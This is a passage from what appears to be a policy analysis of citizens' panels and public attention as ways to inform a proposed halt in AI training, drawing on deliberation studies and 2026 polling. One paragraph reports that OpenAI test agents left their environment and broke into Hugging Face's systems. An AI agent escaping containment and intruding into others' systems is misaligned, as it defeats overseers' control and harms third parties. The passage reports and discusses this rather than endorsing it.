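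Members can finish by agreeing on a text or voting privately. A text gives reasons, which politicians need, but a tired, outnumbered member may accept it despite disagreeing. A private vote shows how many people disagree but not why. The Swiss panel combined the two by editing its proposals on a large screen and voting where members couldn't agree. In Denmark, the experts could correct factual mistakes in a panel's report but not change its opinions, which is a simple safeguard for any technical subject. Readers should be suspicious of near-unanimity on a question that divides the country, especially if the wording is vague.

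### What one panel might cost

Suppose an American panel of 40 spends four weekends on whether to delay AI training. The prices below are rough guesses.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 20,000 letters at $1.50 | $30,000 |
| Members' pay, 8 days at $250 each | $80,000 |
| Travel, hotels and meals, $900 per member per weekend | $144,000 |
| Childcare and other support | $20,000 |
| 6 facilitators for 10 days at $1,000 | $60,000 |
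| 12 expert witnesses at $2,000 | $24,000 |
| 3 staff for 6 months at $9,000 a month | $162,000 |
| Venue, 8 days at $6,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | $568,000 |

At the Swiss rate, 20,000 letters would produce about 500 volunteers, enough to balance the group on several characteristics. The total cost is about $14,000 per member. Eight days is roughly the fifty hours of study in the earlier examples. If all 150 million voters studied for that long, their time would be worth $90 billion, about 160,000 times the total cost of the group.

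Meeting online would remove most of the travel and venue costs. The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence brought 40 people together online over eight days (Zhang, 2024, *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*).

The panel would need about three months for recruitment and preparation, two for the weekend meetings and one for the report. A six-week delay in training would end before the first meeting. A year would be long enough, but organisers could also start without waiting for a slowdown.

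### How much members learn

For a long time, the main evidence that panels understood technical subjects was the reports they wrote. Danish panels produced coherent reports on subjects such as gene technology. More recently, 24 people in Ireland made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). But members can write a sensible report by repeating what a persuasive witness told them, so testing their understanding gives better evidence.

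In 2017, South Korea's government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Over about a month of study and discussion, their average score on an eight-question quiz rose from about three to six. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the quiz more than once, which is why a control group is useful. The citizens voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors.

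America in One Room, a 2019 Deliberative Poll of 523 registered voters, had a control group. PolicyEd reports that participants' policy views had mostly returned to where they started a year later. But participants who had begun with little interest in politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to know which party controlled the House and Senate. This is encouraging, though party control of Congress is much easier to learn than how an AI system works.

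The best evidence on AI comes from Meta's forum in November 2025, in which 319 Americans discussed AI glasses and other wearable devices. They read briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts with competing views. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab tested the participants before and after.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51% | 79% |
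| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
| What it means for an AI to hallucinate | 38% | 55% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data large language models use | 12% | 13% |

Participants learned definitions but not much about how the systems work, which matters more for judging technical AI risk. Even after the forum, only 55% answered the hallucination question correctly, close to the 51% in the Searchlight survey, whose respondents had no preparation, although the questions may have differed. The last question may have been a bad one, since hardly anyone got it right before or after the forum. A control group also filled in the surveys, but the lab reports knowledge scores only for participants, so some of the gains could come from practice with the questions. The forum was also about gadgets, and a panel on loss of control might spend longer on how developers train AI.

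Other AI panels have relied on members' self-reports. Zhang reports that nearly all 40 members of the US assembly felt informed enough to tell someone what AI is and does. The gap between confidence and knowledge in the Rutgers survey is a good reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

These panels also show little about how people handle conflict between experts. The Swiss members gave the facilitators 9.7 out of 11 for taking opposing arguments into account, but that score measures satisfaction. To test understanding, organisers could ask each member to explain the best argument against their own conclusion, and have experts on that side mark the answer without knowing who wrote it.

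### Whether discussion distorts opinions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *On a danger of deliberative democracy* that discussion can make a group's views more extreme. If most members are already a little worried about AI, they will hear more arguments for worrying than against it, and may leave very worried. Better-educated or richer members might also pull the others towards their opinions.

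*Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) looked for these effects in 21 Deliberative Polls. Across 2,601 combinations of small group and issue, it checked whether members' opinions had become more alike, more extreme, or closer to those of the men, the better educated and the better off. It found no strong or regular tendency towards any of these. This is good evidence that discussion doesn't have to distort opinions, but Deliberative Polls have moderators, balanced briefings and private questionnaires. A panel that has to agree on a text puts more pressure on its members. Movement towards the views of the better educated also isn't always a distortion, since they may have known something useful.

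Organisers can influence a panel less noticeably than a loud member can. Pop Stefanija and Heyman point out in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* that the design of a citizens' jury affects who can speak and what members can know. At the Swiss assembly, the professor who introduced AI on the first day and spoke again on the second worked for the organiser, the EPFL AI Center. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example. Before the assembly, 63% of survey respondents were very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the final proposals dealt specifically with that danger. The members may have reached these conclusions by themselves, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily notice when an argument has been left out.

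Companies have an interest in how such events turn out. Meta sells AI glasses, and the proposals about them at its forum covered who should control the glasses and when they should record, but not whether anyone should sell them. Outside review helps somewhat. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance for a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and other companies.

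Participants in AI panels have often ended up liking AI more. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, participants viewed AI's effect on their lives more positively afterwards. The Swiss members also became more favourable. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* reports that, according to organisers of the British People's Panel on AI, members grew more hopeful once they understood the limits of current systems. Some of those limits have since disappeared, so part of the reassurance may be out of date. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a Deliberative Poll with a control group, in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses. The control group makes it likely that the event caused the change, but it can't show whether different organisers would have shifted opinion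 in the same direction.

### An audience that chose itself

An event in March 2026 moved people the other way. About 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped because respondents chose between broad bands. Most of them (61%) didn't change their answer.

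Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it. The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

This shows that an hour can change some people's minds, but not that they understood the risk better, because nobody tested their knowledge. Greg Kestin, who led the conversation, raised objections, but there was no opposing expert. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. The audience was unusual too, since 93% agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

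A lottery would have brought in more people who had never thought about the subject or found it silly. It wouldn't have removed self-selection, since only 2.5% of the Swiss invitees were available volunteers, but the organisers could have measured and partly corrected for that. A better experiment would randomly assign volunteers from a lottery to three panels on the same question. An organisation worried about extinction could run one panel, a sceptical organisation could run another, and the two could run the third together. If all three panels reached similar conclusions and did well on the same test, it would be hard to say the organisers had produced the result. At about $570,000 each, the panels would cost about $1.7 million.

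### Objections to relying on panels

The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) argues against leaving technical questions to experts, because panel members hear and question experts, and because randomly chosen groups have made good decisions even in highly technical areas. It's hard to verify that a decision was good, and the scores from Meta's forum aren't evidence that members could judge a safety test for themselves. The argument is more convincing if experts supply the facts and the panel decides how much risk is acceptable.

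DemocracyNext favours assemblies but admits that they are slow, need a lot of resources and are hard to scale up. Slowness is a particular problem for AI, because a briefing from January may be wrong by June. Organisers could call the same members back for a day whenever something important changed, which would cost much less than starting again. But the members would learn more each time and so become less like the public they came from.

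Some political scientists object more deeply that minipublics promise democracy without politics. In their view, people mostly take part in politics as members of parties, unions, churches and movements, which have interests to defend. These groups last, so their members learn to bargain and to accept a loss today because they may win later. They argue that strangers who reason together for four weekends have no power and cannot hold anyone to a compromise. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the kind of process these critics prefer, in which doctors, patients and donors' families in the United States argued for about a decade over an algorithm for allocating kidneys and reached a compromise that most of them could accept. If slowing AI needs an argument like that, a one-year delay would be much too short.

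A defender can reply that a panel can advise Congress without replacing any of this, leaving parties and campaigners to argue over its report. These critics accept that citizens' juries can play a supporting role. Kidney patients also knew who they were and had a strong reason to organise. An AI system that escaped control could harm almost anyone, and most people belong to no group that speaks for them on the subject, while AI companies can afford lobbyists. A lottery gives some of these unorganised people a hearing but no way to make Congress listen, so a panel's recommendations will probably have no effect unless a party, a union or a campaign takes them up.

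## Getting a citizens' panel's findings to the wider public

A citizens' panel teaches only its members. If 40 Americans spent four weekends studying a one-year halt in AI training, about 150 million other voters would know no more about it than before and would still have little reason to find out. The argument that a slowdown would let the public learn is about those voters, so a panel helps only if its findings reach them and change what they know or how they vote. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in Oregon.

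### Oregon's one-page statement

Oregonians can put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures. Since 2010, a few of these measures have gone through a Citizens' Initiative Review before the vote. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, a state commission chooses a measure and recruits 18 to 24 voters, balanced by place, party, voting history and age. The panel hears both campaigns over three to five days and writes up its key findings and the best arguments on each side, in no more than 250 words each. The state prints this page in the official voters' pamphlet and mails it to every household with a registered voter. Oregon votes by mail, so voters receive the findings at about the same time as their ballots, without having to look for them.

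John Gastil, a communication scholar, has studied the review with colleagues since it began. He had proposed something similar a decade earlier, as he explains in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (2017), so he isn't a disinterested observer. In the first year, 20–25% of Oregonians had heard of the review before the pamphlet arrived, and 42% of likely voters had by the last week of the campaign (Gastil and Knobloch, *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*). The figure was 51% in 2012 (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews*, 2013) and stayed between 51% and 54% until 2016 (Gastil, *How a Citizens' Initiative Review Can Improve Elections*).

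Fewer people read the statements. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a presentation to Oregon's legislature, reports that among those who had already voted when interviewers called, 29% had read at least one in 2010, 43% in 2012 and 44% in 2014. The 2010 figure comes from only 68 people. The samples resembled the electorate in party and demographics, but response rates were between 3% and 9%, and people who agree to a phone survey about politics are probably more likely than others to read a voters' pamphlet. The true shares could therefore easily be lower.

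### What reading it did

One of the first measures to go through the review proposed much longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders, and jail for repeat drunk drivers. About 70% of voters supported it in September 2010. The panel opposed it 21 to 3, partly because it could have put teenagers in prison for many years for "sexting."

Gastil and Knobloch randomly assigned voters who hadn't yet seen the pamphlet to read the panel's statement, the official summary, a letter introducing the pamphlet, or nothing. Among those who had decided how to vote, 40% of the statement's readers supported the measure, compared with about two-thirds of the other groups. But only 45% of the statement's readers had decided, compared with 56% of those who saw the letter or nothing. Counting the undecided, support was about 18% among the statement's readers and 38% in these two comparison groups, while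 opposition was 27% and 18%. The statement therefore increased indecision slightly more than opposition, by about 11 percentage points compared with 9.

The measure passed anyway, with 57% of the vote. In Gastil and Knobloch's rough reconstruction, 60% of voters were unaware of the statement and 66% of them supported the measure, while 20% read it thoroughly and only 35% of them supported it. If everyone had voted like the unaware group, the measure would have received 66%, so the review may have reduced its vote by nine points. That is a big effect for one page of text, but it is not a measured one, because Gastil and Knobloch chose these figures partly to fit the election result.

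The effects on knowledge are better established but smaller. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023) pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters, in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*. People who read a statement answered true-or-false questions about the measure more accurately, by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. The article gives the rise in correct answers as about 10 percentage points in one place and about 16 in another, and the lower figure fits the small average effect better. People who read the statements got 50% of answers right, compared with 44% for those who read official voter guides. Democrats and Republicans learned about the same amount.

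Lau and Redlawsk found that shortcuts mostly helped people who already understood politics, but the panel statements helped people more evenly. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (2025), Ársælsson and Gastil found similar gains whatever people's education or interest in politics. Asian, Black and Hispanic readers gained slightly less than white readers. The share of confidently correct answers rose by about seven percentage points among Hispanic readers and ten among white readers. All these experiments tested people right after they read the page, so they can't show how much anyone remembered later.

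The sentencing review was the only one that produced no overall gain in accuracy, even though its statement had a large effect on how people planned to vote. The questions may not have covered what readers had learned. But it's also possible for a panel to change votes without making voters much better informed.

### Why the reviews stopped

A review costs roughly $75,000, or about three cents per registered voter in Oregon. The law that created the programme provided no public money and bars corporations, unions and political committees from contributing. Donations ran out. Gastil (2022) wrote in *Can Voters Trust Each Other?* that there had been no official panel since the 2016 election, and the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020) attributes the missing reviews in 2018 and 2020 to a lack of funding. Massachusetts considered a version with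 public funding, but the proposal never came to a vote.

Downs's problem also applies to funding the pamphlet. Every voter would gain a little from a better one, but none has a reason to pay for it. A national panel on AI would need a budget that doesn't depend on donors, particularly since the richest potential donors own AI companies.

### Ireland and British Columbia

Ireland's panels were better known, and their recommendations led to national votes. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legal abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban in 2018. In an exit poll that year, about two-thirds of voters said they knew of the assembly. Researchers have found that people who knew about the panels were more likely to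 vote yes.

That link is weaker evidence than Oregon's experiments because nobody assigned voters at random to hear about the assembly. People who follow the news closely may have been more likely to know about it and also more liberal. A convention's support wasn't enough to win a vote, either. On the same day in 2015, 73% of voters rejected another of its proposals, which would have let younger people stand for president.

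In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens and a chair spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and recommended the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates. Fred Cutler and other political scientists surveyed voters before the 2005 referendum. Many knew little about the proposed system, but those who knew about the assembly, and that its members were ordinary people, were more likely to support the proposal. It won 58% of the vote, just short of the 60% it needed, but only 39% in a second referendum in 2009. The campaigns differed, but support plausibly fell in part because fewer voters remembered the assembly.

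Irish voters had argued about marriage and abortion for decades, and many had personal experience to draw on. A halt in AI training is more like British Columbia's electoral reform, a technical proposal that most people had never thought about. On such a subject, knowing who made a recommendation can easily matter more than its content.

### Trusting a panel, or deferring to it

Mark Warren and Gastil defended this kind of influence in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015). Nobody can study every issue, so citizens have to decide when to take part themselves and when to trust someone else. Parties and campaign groups know a lot but want to win. A minipublic's members have had time to learn and have no careers or donors to protect, so Warren and Gastil think it can serve as a "trusted information proxy" for other citizens.

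The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who simply adopt a panel's conclusion are letting themselves be ruled by people they didn't choose and can't remove. Organisers' claim that a panel resembles the public is true mainly at the beginning, because the members then spend days learning things the public hasn't. Most citizens may therefore not share the panel's final opinion. If the country follows it anyway, the majority has to obey a policy that nobody has persuaded them to accept.

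A voter also can't tell whether she would have joined the panel's majority. If 26 of 40 members supported a halt and she knew nothing else, she might estimate that she had about a 65% chance of agreeing with them after the same study. With the 21-to-3 split in Oregon, the chance would be about 88%. Deferring to a panel is therefore much more reasonable when its members nearly all agree, though a voter with unusual values could still be among the few who would disagree.

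Gastil replies that the Oregon statement is a map rather than a shortcut, because it points out facts and misleading arguments but leaves the decision to voters. The surveys partly support this. Even in the last week of the 2010 campaign, most people who had read a statement didn't know how the panel had voted, so they can't have been copying its verdict. He also points out in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (2014) that voters with little information already rely on shortcuts, such as party cues. Someone who switches from following her party to following a panel gives up no independent judgment.

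Lafont's objection is therefore strongest against a panel whose decision becomes law, and fairly weak against a page of arguments in a pamphlet. She accepts panels that help citizens challenge one another and examine an issue. For a vote on AI, the panel's statement could open with the evidence and arguments and leave out the panel's vote. It would probably have less influence, since British Columbians seem to have been swayed partly by who recommended the change.

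It's not clear how much trust matters in practice. *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics?* describes experiments in three US states, where people were on average unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrusting them. The panels' statements still improved their knowledge and affected their votes, largely regardless of trust, so a well-written page may be useful even to a reader who doesn't care who wrote it. However, the pooled study by Gastil and colleagues found modestly larger gains among people with more faith in public deliberation.

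### Three ways to reach more people

Running many panels at once would directly reach very few people. Putting 1% of American voters through a panel like the one costed earlier would take 37,500 panels and about $21 billion. But ten panels would cost under $6 million, and if they agreed, they would partly answer Lafont's objection by showing more reliably what citizens tend to conclude after studying the question.

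Broadcasting costs far less per person, but viewers do not get the same experience as participants. In October 1999, Australian television showed a Deliberative Poll on whether the country should become a republic. The participants moved strongly towards yes. Two weeks later, the country voted no by 55% to 45%. Viewers had seen a few hours of edited discussion and could stop watching at any time.

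The newest approach is to let software run the discussion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. It works in small groups:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
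3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the best ones.
4. The members rank these statements and criticise the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write a revised statement, and the members vote again.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues see such systems as a promising way to avoid the expense of large assemblies, though several of them also worked on the machine.

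The system could handle a million groups as easily as one. Paying 1.5 million voters $15 each for an hour of their time would cost about $22 million, roughly a thousandth of the cost of 37,500 panels. But unlike panel members, the participants never talk to each other, hear an expert or check a fact. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that programmers write down a chatbot's rules, the system could produce a clear statement based on that mistake and they might all endorse it, so agreement would be a poor measure of learning.

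A single consensus statement may also be the wrong goal on a halt, because people disagree about how much risk to accept. Summerfield and colleagues describe another method, in which a model writes a set of statements that together represent the range of opinion in a group. This would tell legislators more than one bland paragraph. With either method, organisers would have to publish the original opinions so that outsiders could check the summaries, especially if the model came from a company that the halt would affect.

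Software also can't make people take part. In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington built the Living Voters Guide, a website where people could read, rate and write arguments about Washington's ballot measures. The state had over three million registered voters, but according to Gastil, only about 2,000 people stayed on the site for more than ten minutes and 477 opened an account. An AI assistant has a better chance of reaching people because they already use one for other things. If someone asked it about a halt, it could show them the panel's statement and answer questions about it.

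### How many voters a national AI panel could reach

The United States has no national referendum or national voters' pamphlet, so any estimate has to rely on data from the states. The table assumes 150 million voters and a one-page statement on a one-year halt. It also assumes that reading the page raises the share of correct answers by ten points, as in the pooled experiments.

| How the statement reaches voters | Share who read it | Readers | Rise in correct answers across all voters |
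|---|---|---|---|
| By post with the ballot, once voters are used to it (Oregon, 2012) | 43% | 65 million | 4.3 points |
| By post with the ballot, first time (Oregon, 2010) | 29% | 44 million | 2.9 points |
| News coverage only | 2% | 3 million | 0.2 points |
| Website only (Living Voters Guide) | 0.06% | About 80,000 | Less than 0.01 points |

The news figure is a guess, based on 20% of voters hearing about the panel, as in Oregon before the pamphlet arrived, and one in ten of those looking up the statement. If survey respondents were about twice as likely as other people to read the pamphlet, the first-time figure would fall to around 15%. A reasonable estimate for a first national panel is therefore that 15% to 30% of voters would read the statement if it were mailed to them, and a few percent at most if it were not. Printing and mailing the statement to about 130 million households at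 50 cents each would cost $65 million, more than a hundred times as much as the panel.

Even the best case in the table would raise average knowledge by only about four points, so a panel can't get most people to know the facts. It could still affect a decision. If 30% of voters read the panel's statement and it moved a tenth of those readers from supporting a halt to opposing it, or the other way, the margin would change by six points.

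A delay would help with some of this, because the panel needs about six months and Ireland took another one to two years to get from a recommendation to a vote. But a two-year slowdown would include only one federal election, so a national panel's findings would probably be read no more widely than Oregon's were in the first year. Congress could improve on that by setting up the panel and paying for the mailing before any slowdown began.

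## Estimating how long public attention to AI risk will last

Voters who get a panel's statement with their ballots in November 2028 will probably read it only if they still care about AI. Anthony Downs, who explained why voters stay ignorant, argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that Americans' sense of crisis depends less on how bad a problem is than on a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom.

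### Downs's five stages

The issue-attention cycle has five stages. Downs thought they almost always come in the same order, though each can be long or short.

1. The pre-problem stage. Something is badly wrong and a few experts or campaigners are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. People suddenly become alarmed, often because of dramatic events, and also confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
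3. Realising the cost. People gradually see that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Drivers dislike smog, for example, but want to keep their cars.
4. Decline. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then the public is usually discovering another problem.
5. The post-problem stage. Interest stays low apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government created earlier usually survive.

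Downs's main example was the environment, and public interest in it had begun to fade before he published. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, an article in *Resources*, reports that the share of Americans in Harris polls who named pollution among the biggest problems dropped sharply after 1970. It attributes the drop to the rise of other issues and a lack of news coverage, since people tend to answer such questions with whatever is in the news.

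### Whether AI risk is likely to fade

Not every issue goes through the cycle. Downs thought the ones that do usually have three traits: most people don't suffer from the problem themselves, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting or has stopped being exciting.

Hardly anyone has suffered from technical AI risk so far. When Downs was writing, poverty and unemployment each affected millions of people but usually less than 15% of the population, which he considered too few to hold everyone else's attention. An AI system that escaped control could harm everybody, but people don't feel a future danger every week as they feel food prices. By this test, public attention to AI risk should fade even faster than attention to poverty did.

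Many people also benefit from the technology that creates the risk. More than a billion people use AI, and a halt would be expensive for AI companies' employees and investors. However, Simonpoli (2023) points out that people can more easily demand change when they can blame a small group, such as oil companies, than when most people would have to change their own behaviour. The leaders of AI companies are such a group, since about three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in them.

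AI risk is exciting mainly when something goes wrong. In a passage Simonpoli quotes, Downs argues that a problem has to be dramatic to hold people's interest, because much of the public treats news as entertainment. AI agents breaking into a company's computers make a better story than a model passing its safety tests. But AI changes much faster than pollution or poverty, so journalists rarely run out of new things to report.

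Downs also believed that a problem is usually at its worst before the public notices it. AI risk may well get worse afterward, because the systems are becoming more capable. If interest fades as quickly as it usually does, people could stop paying attention while the danger is growing.

### Testing the cycle on agencies and newspapers

Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea with data on the US federal government. It listed 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade.

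They also compared these peaks with the problems that Americans had named in Gallup polls. In seven of 12 areas, the government was busiest in the decade when public concern was highest, and in another four, including the environment, it was busiest in the decade after. Two-thirds of the changes to environmental agencies came in the 1970s and early 1980s, when pollution had already dropped down the Harris list.

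Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after the peak decade in five areas. It was 66% higher afterwards on average, which supports Downs's claim that problems get more attention after a surge than before it. The figure is a bit unreliable because one of the five areas was education, where activity was highest in the 1970s by their own count, so its peak hadn't clearly passed.

Decades are too coarse to show how long a surge of attention lasts, but researchers have tracked news coverage of climate change for years, which makes it a more useful case. *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* (Hulme, 2022) lists four peaks in Western media attention: 1989–91, 2006–09, 2015–16 and 2019–21. The peaks lasted three calendar years on average and covered 12 of the 33 years from 1989 to 2021. The gaps between them were 14, five and two years.

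Coverage of climate change is well below its last peak. Worldwide, it was 38% lower in 2025 than in 2021, according to *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest* (2026). The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Uncharted territory* (2026) reports that it fell by almost 28% more in the first seven months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. Grist counted 646 *New York Times* articles mentioning the subject in October 2021 and 221 in January 2026. In American online news, the share of pieces containing the words "climate change" fell from 2.4% in 2021 to 1.3% in 2025, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026).

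Greenhouse gas emissions reached new highs over the same period, so coverage wasn't following the severity of the problem. Public boredom doesn't fully explain the coverage either, because editors and politicians can drop a subject before their audience does. In 2025, coverage of climate change fell while readers' interest in it was rising.

The climate record therefore only partly fits Downs's cycle. Attention fell while the problem got worse, but it came back three times, and these returns were much bigger than the occasional revivals he described. It also hasn't fallen back to where it started. Even after the recent decline, coverage in 2025 was the tenth highest in 22 years.

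### Laws that outlast the surge

A short surge of attention can still have lasting effects. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains policy with the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which builds partly on Downs. Small communities of specialists and interest groups handle most issues out of public view and change policy slowly. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers get involved and may insist on new rules. News coverage, public concern and hearings can then reinforce one another, so that a fairly small event leads to a large change. Attention eventually moves on, but the specialists now have to work under the new rules.

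American crime policy changed this way in the late 1960s. News coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of people calling crime the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Coverage, hearings and public concern then diverged.

If AI followed the same pattern, a year or two of public interest might be enough for Congress to create a regulator, which could still be inspecting training runs in 2035, when few voters remembered why it existed. A slowdown could therefore be worthwhile even if the public lost interest long before then.

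But a surge of attention doesn't guarantee a law. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that reforms often get weaker before a decision, and they expect public priorities to count for less where institutions make it harder to act. A frightened public is therefore more likely to get hearings on AI than a law. Peters and Hogwood add that governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time. Congress could leave the country with a bad law for decades if it wrote one within weeks of an AI disaster.

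Institutions don't last forever, either. Downs's example of a surviving institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the government set up in 1964 to fight poverty. It was still running in 1972, with less money, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981.

### Attention to AI risk since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction in May. In November, governments held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. All three were prominent in the news.

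They don't seem to have made many people curious about the risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news reports linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. Search data are a rough guide, because people can follow a story on television without looking it up. But if millions of people had been anxious about extinction, more of them would surely have searched for it.

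The most dramatic event so far came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Amodei saw this as a reason to slow down, while critics such as Higgins blamed OpenAI for not restricting its agents properly. Both could be right, but the two accounts could affect public attention differently. People who think that a machine escaped have a reason to worry that another will, but those who blame careless engineers may assume that OpenAI will fix the problem, much as Downs thought Americans initially expect a technological solution to almost everything.

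Most people in Engagious' August focus groups still hadn't heard of the attack. In September, Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the middle of that month, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll at the end of September, people chose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. In AP-NORC's October poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast. Most people clearly want a slower pace, though the size of the majority depends on the wording of the question.

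The events of the summer may not have created this majority. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March, before the attack. Many of these people may have made up their minds for other reasons, such as jobs or schools.

### Worry and salience

People can worry about AI but rarely think about it. When Quinnipiac asked people whether they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 73% said they were, including 38% who were very concerned. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* instead measures salience by asking Americans each month to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers. AI has no category of its own in the results; the nearest is "advancement of computers/technology."

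| Problem named | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic problems | 32% | 36% | 31% |
| The government or poor leadership | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| Immigration | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| Environment, pollution or climate change | Under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Advancement of computers/technology | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | 1% |

AI's share is therefore about 1% at most, unless Gallup counted some worries about it under other headings, such as unemployment. The category was also at 1% in August and below 0.5% in July. In a typical Gallup sample of about 1,000, the rise since July could come from just a few people's answers, so it isn't good evidence that the Hugging Face attack made AI more salient. The September survey began at the start of the month, which was probably too early to show the full effect of the calls for a slowdown.

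People can consider a problem important without naming it first. Americans who name inflation may believe that AI is more dangerous in the long run but that prices are hurting them now. Only 1% name climate change too, though more Americans than that care about it. But the gap between 73% and 1% is large enough to matter to politicians, because a candidate who ignores AI will probably lose few votes.

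Voters gave similar answers on the day of the November midterm elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

Governments can still act on an issue when the public isn't paying attention to it, but Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions then mostly determine policy. For AI, the people still paying attention include lobbyists for some very rich companies.

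Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages might change this. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set, to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The 18 messages were split evenly among six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs came first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

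They offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and they have trouble caring about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Downs had also noticed that some people suppress thoughts of a problem that threatens them. Hulme similarly thinks that stories of inevitable doom from climate change lead to burnout or apathy and can't hold the media's interest for long.

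The test has weaknesses. People had to choose between messages, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many of them. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single badly chosen one could drag down the average, as happened with mental health. Even messages about jobs may not lead to much action, because people in focus groups saw keeping a job as their own responsibility and rarely connected it with politics. Most importantly, the test took place nine months before the Hugging Face attack. Engagious' August groups found an account of the attack persuasive, so existential risk might do better now that messages can describe a real incident.

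By Downs's definitions, AI risk may not have reached alarmed discovery. Experts and campaigners are alarmed, and most people say they are worried when asked, but AI is the first concern that comes to mind for very few. That is closer to the pre-problem stage. If AI risk is still at that stage, the main surge in public attention is still to come, and nobody can measure yet how long it will last.

### Six weeks, two years and ten years

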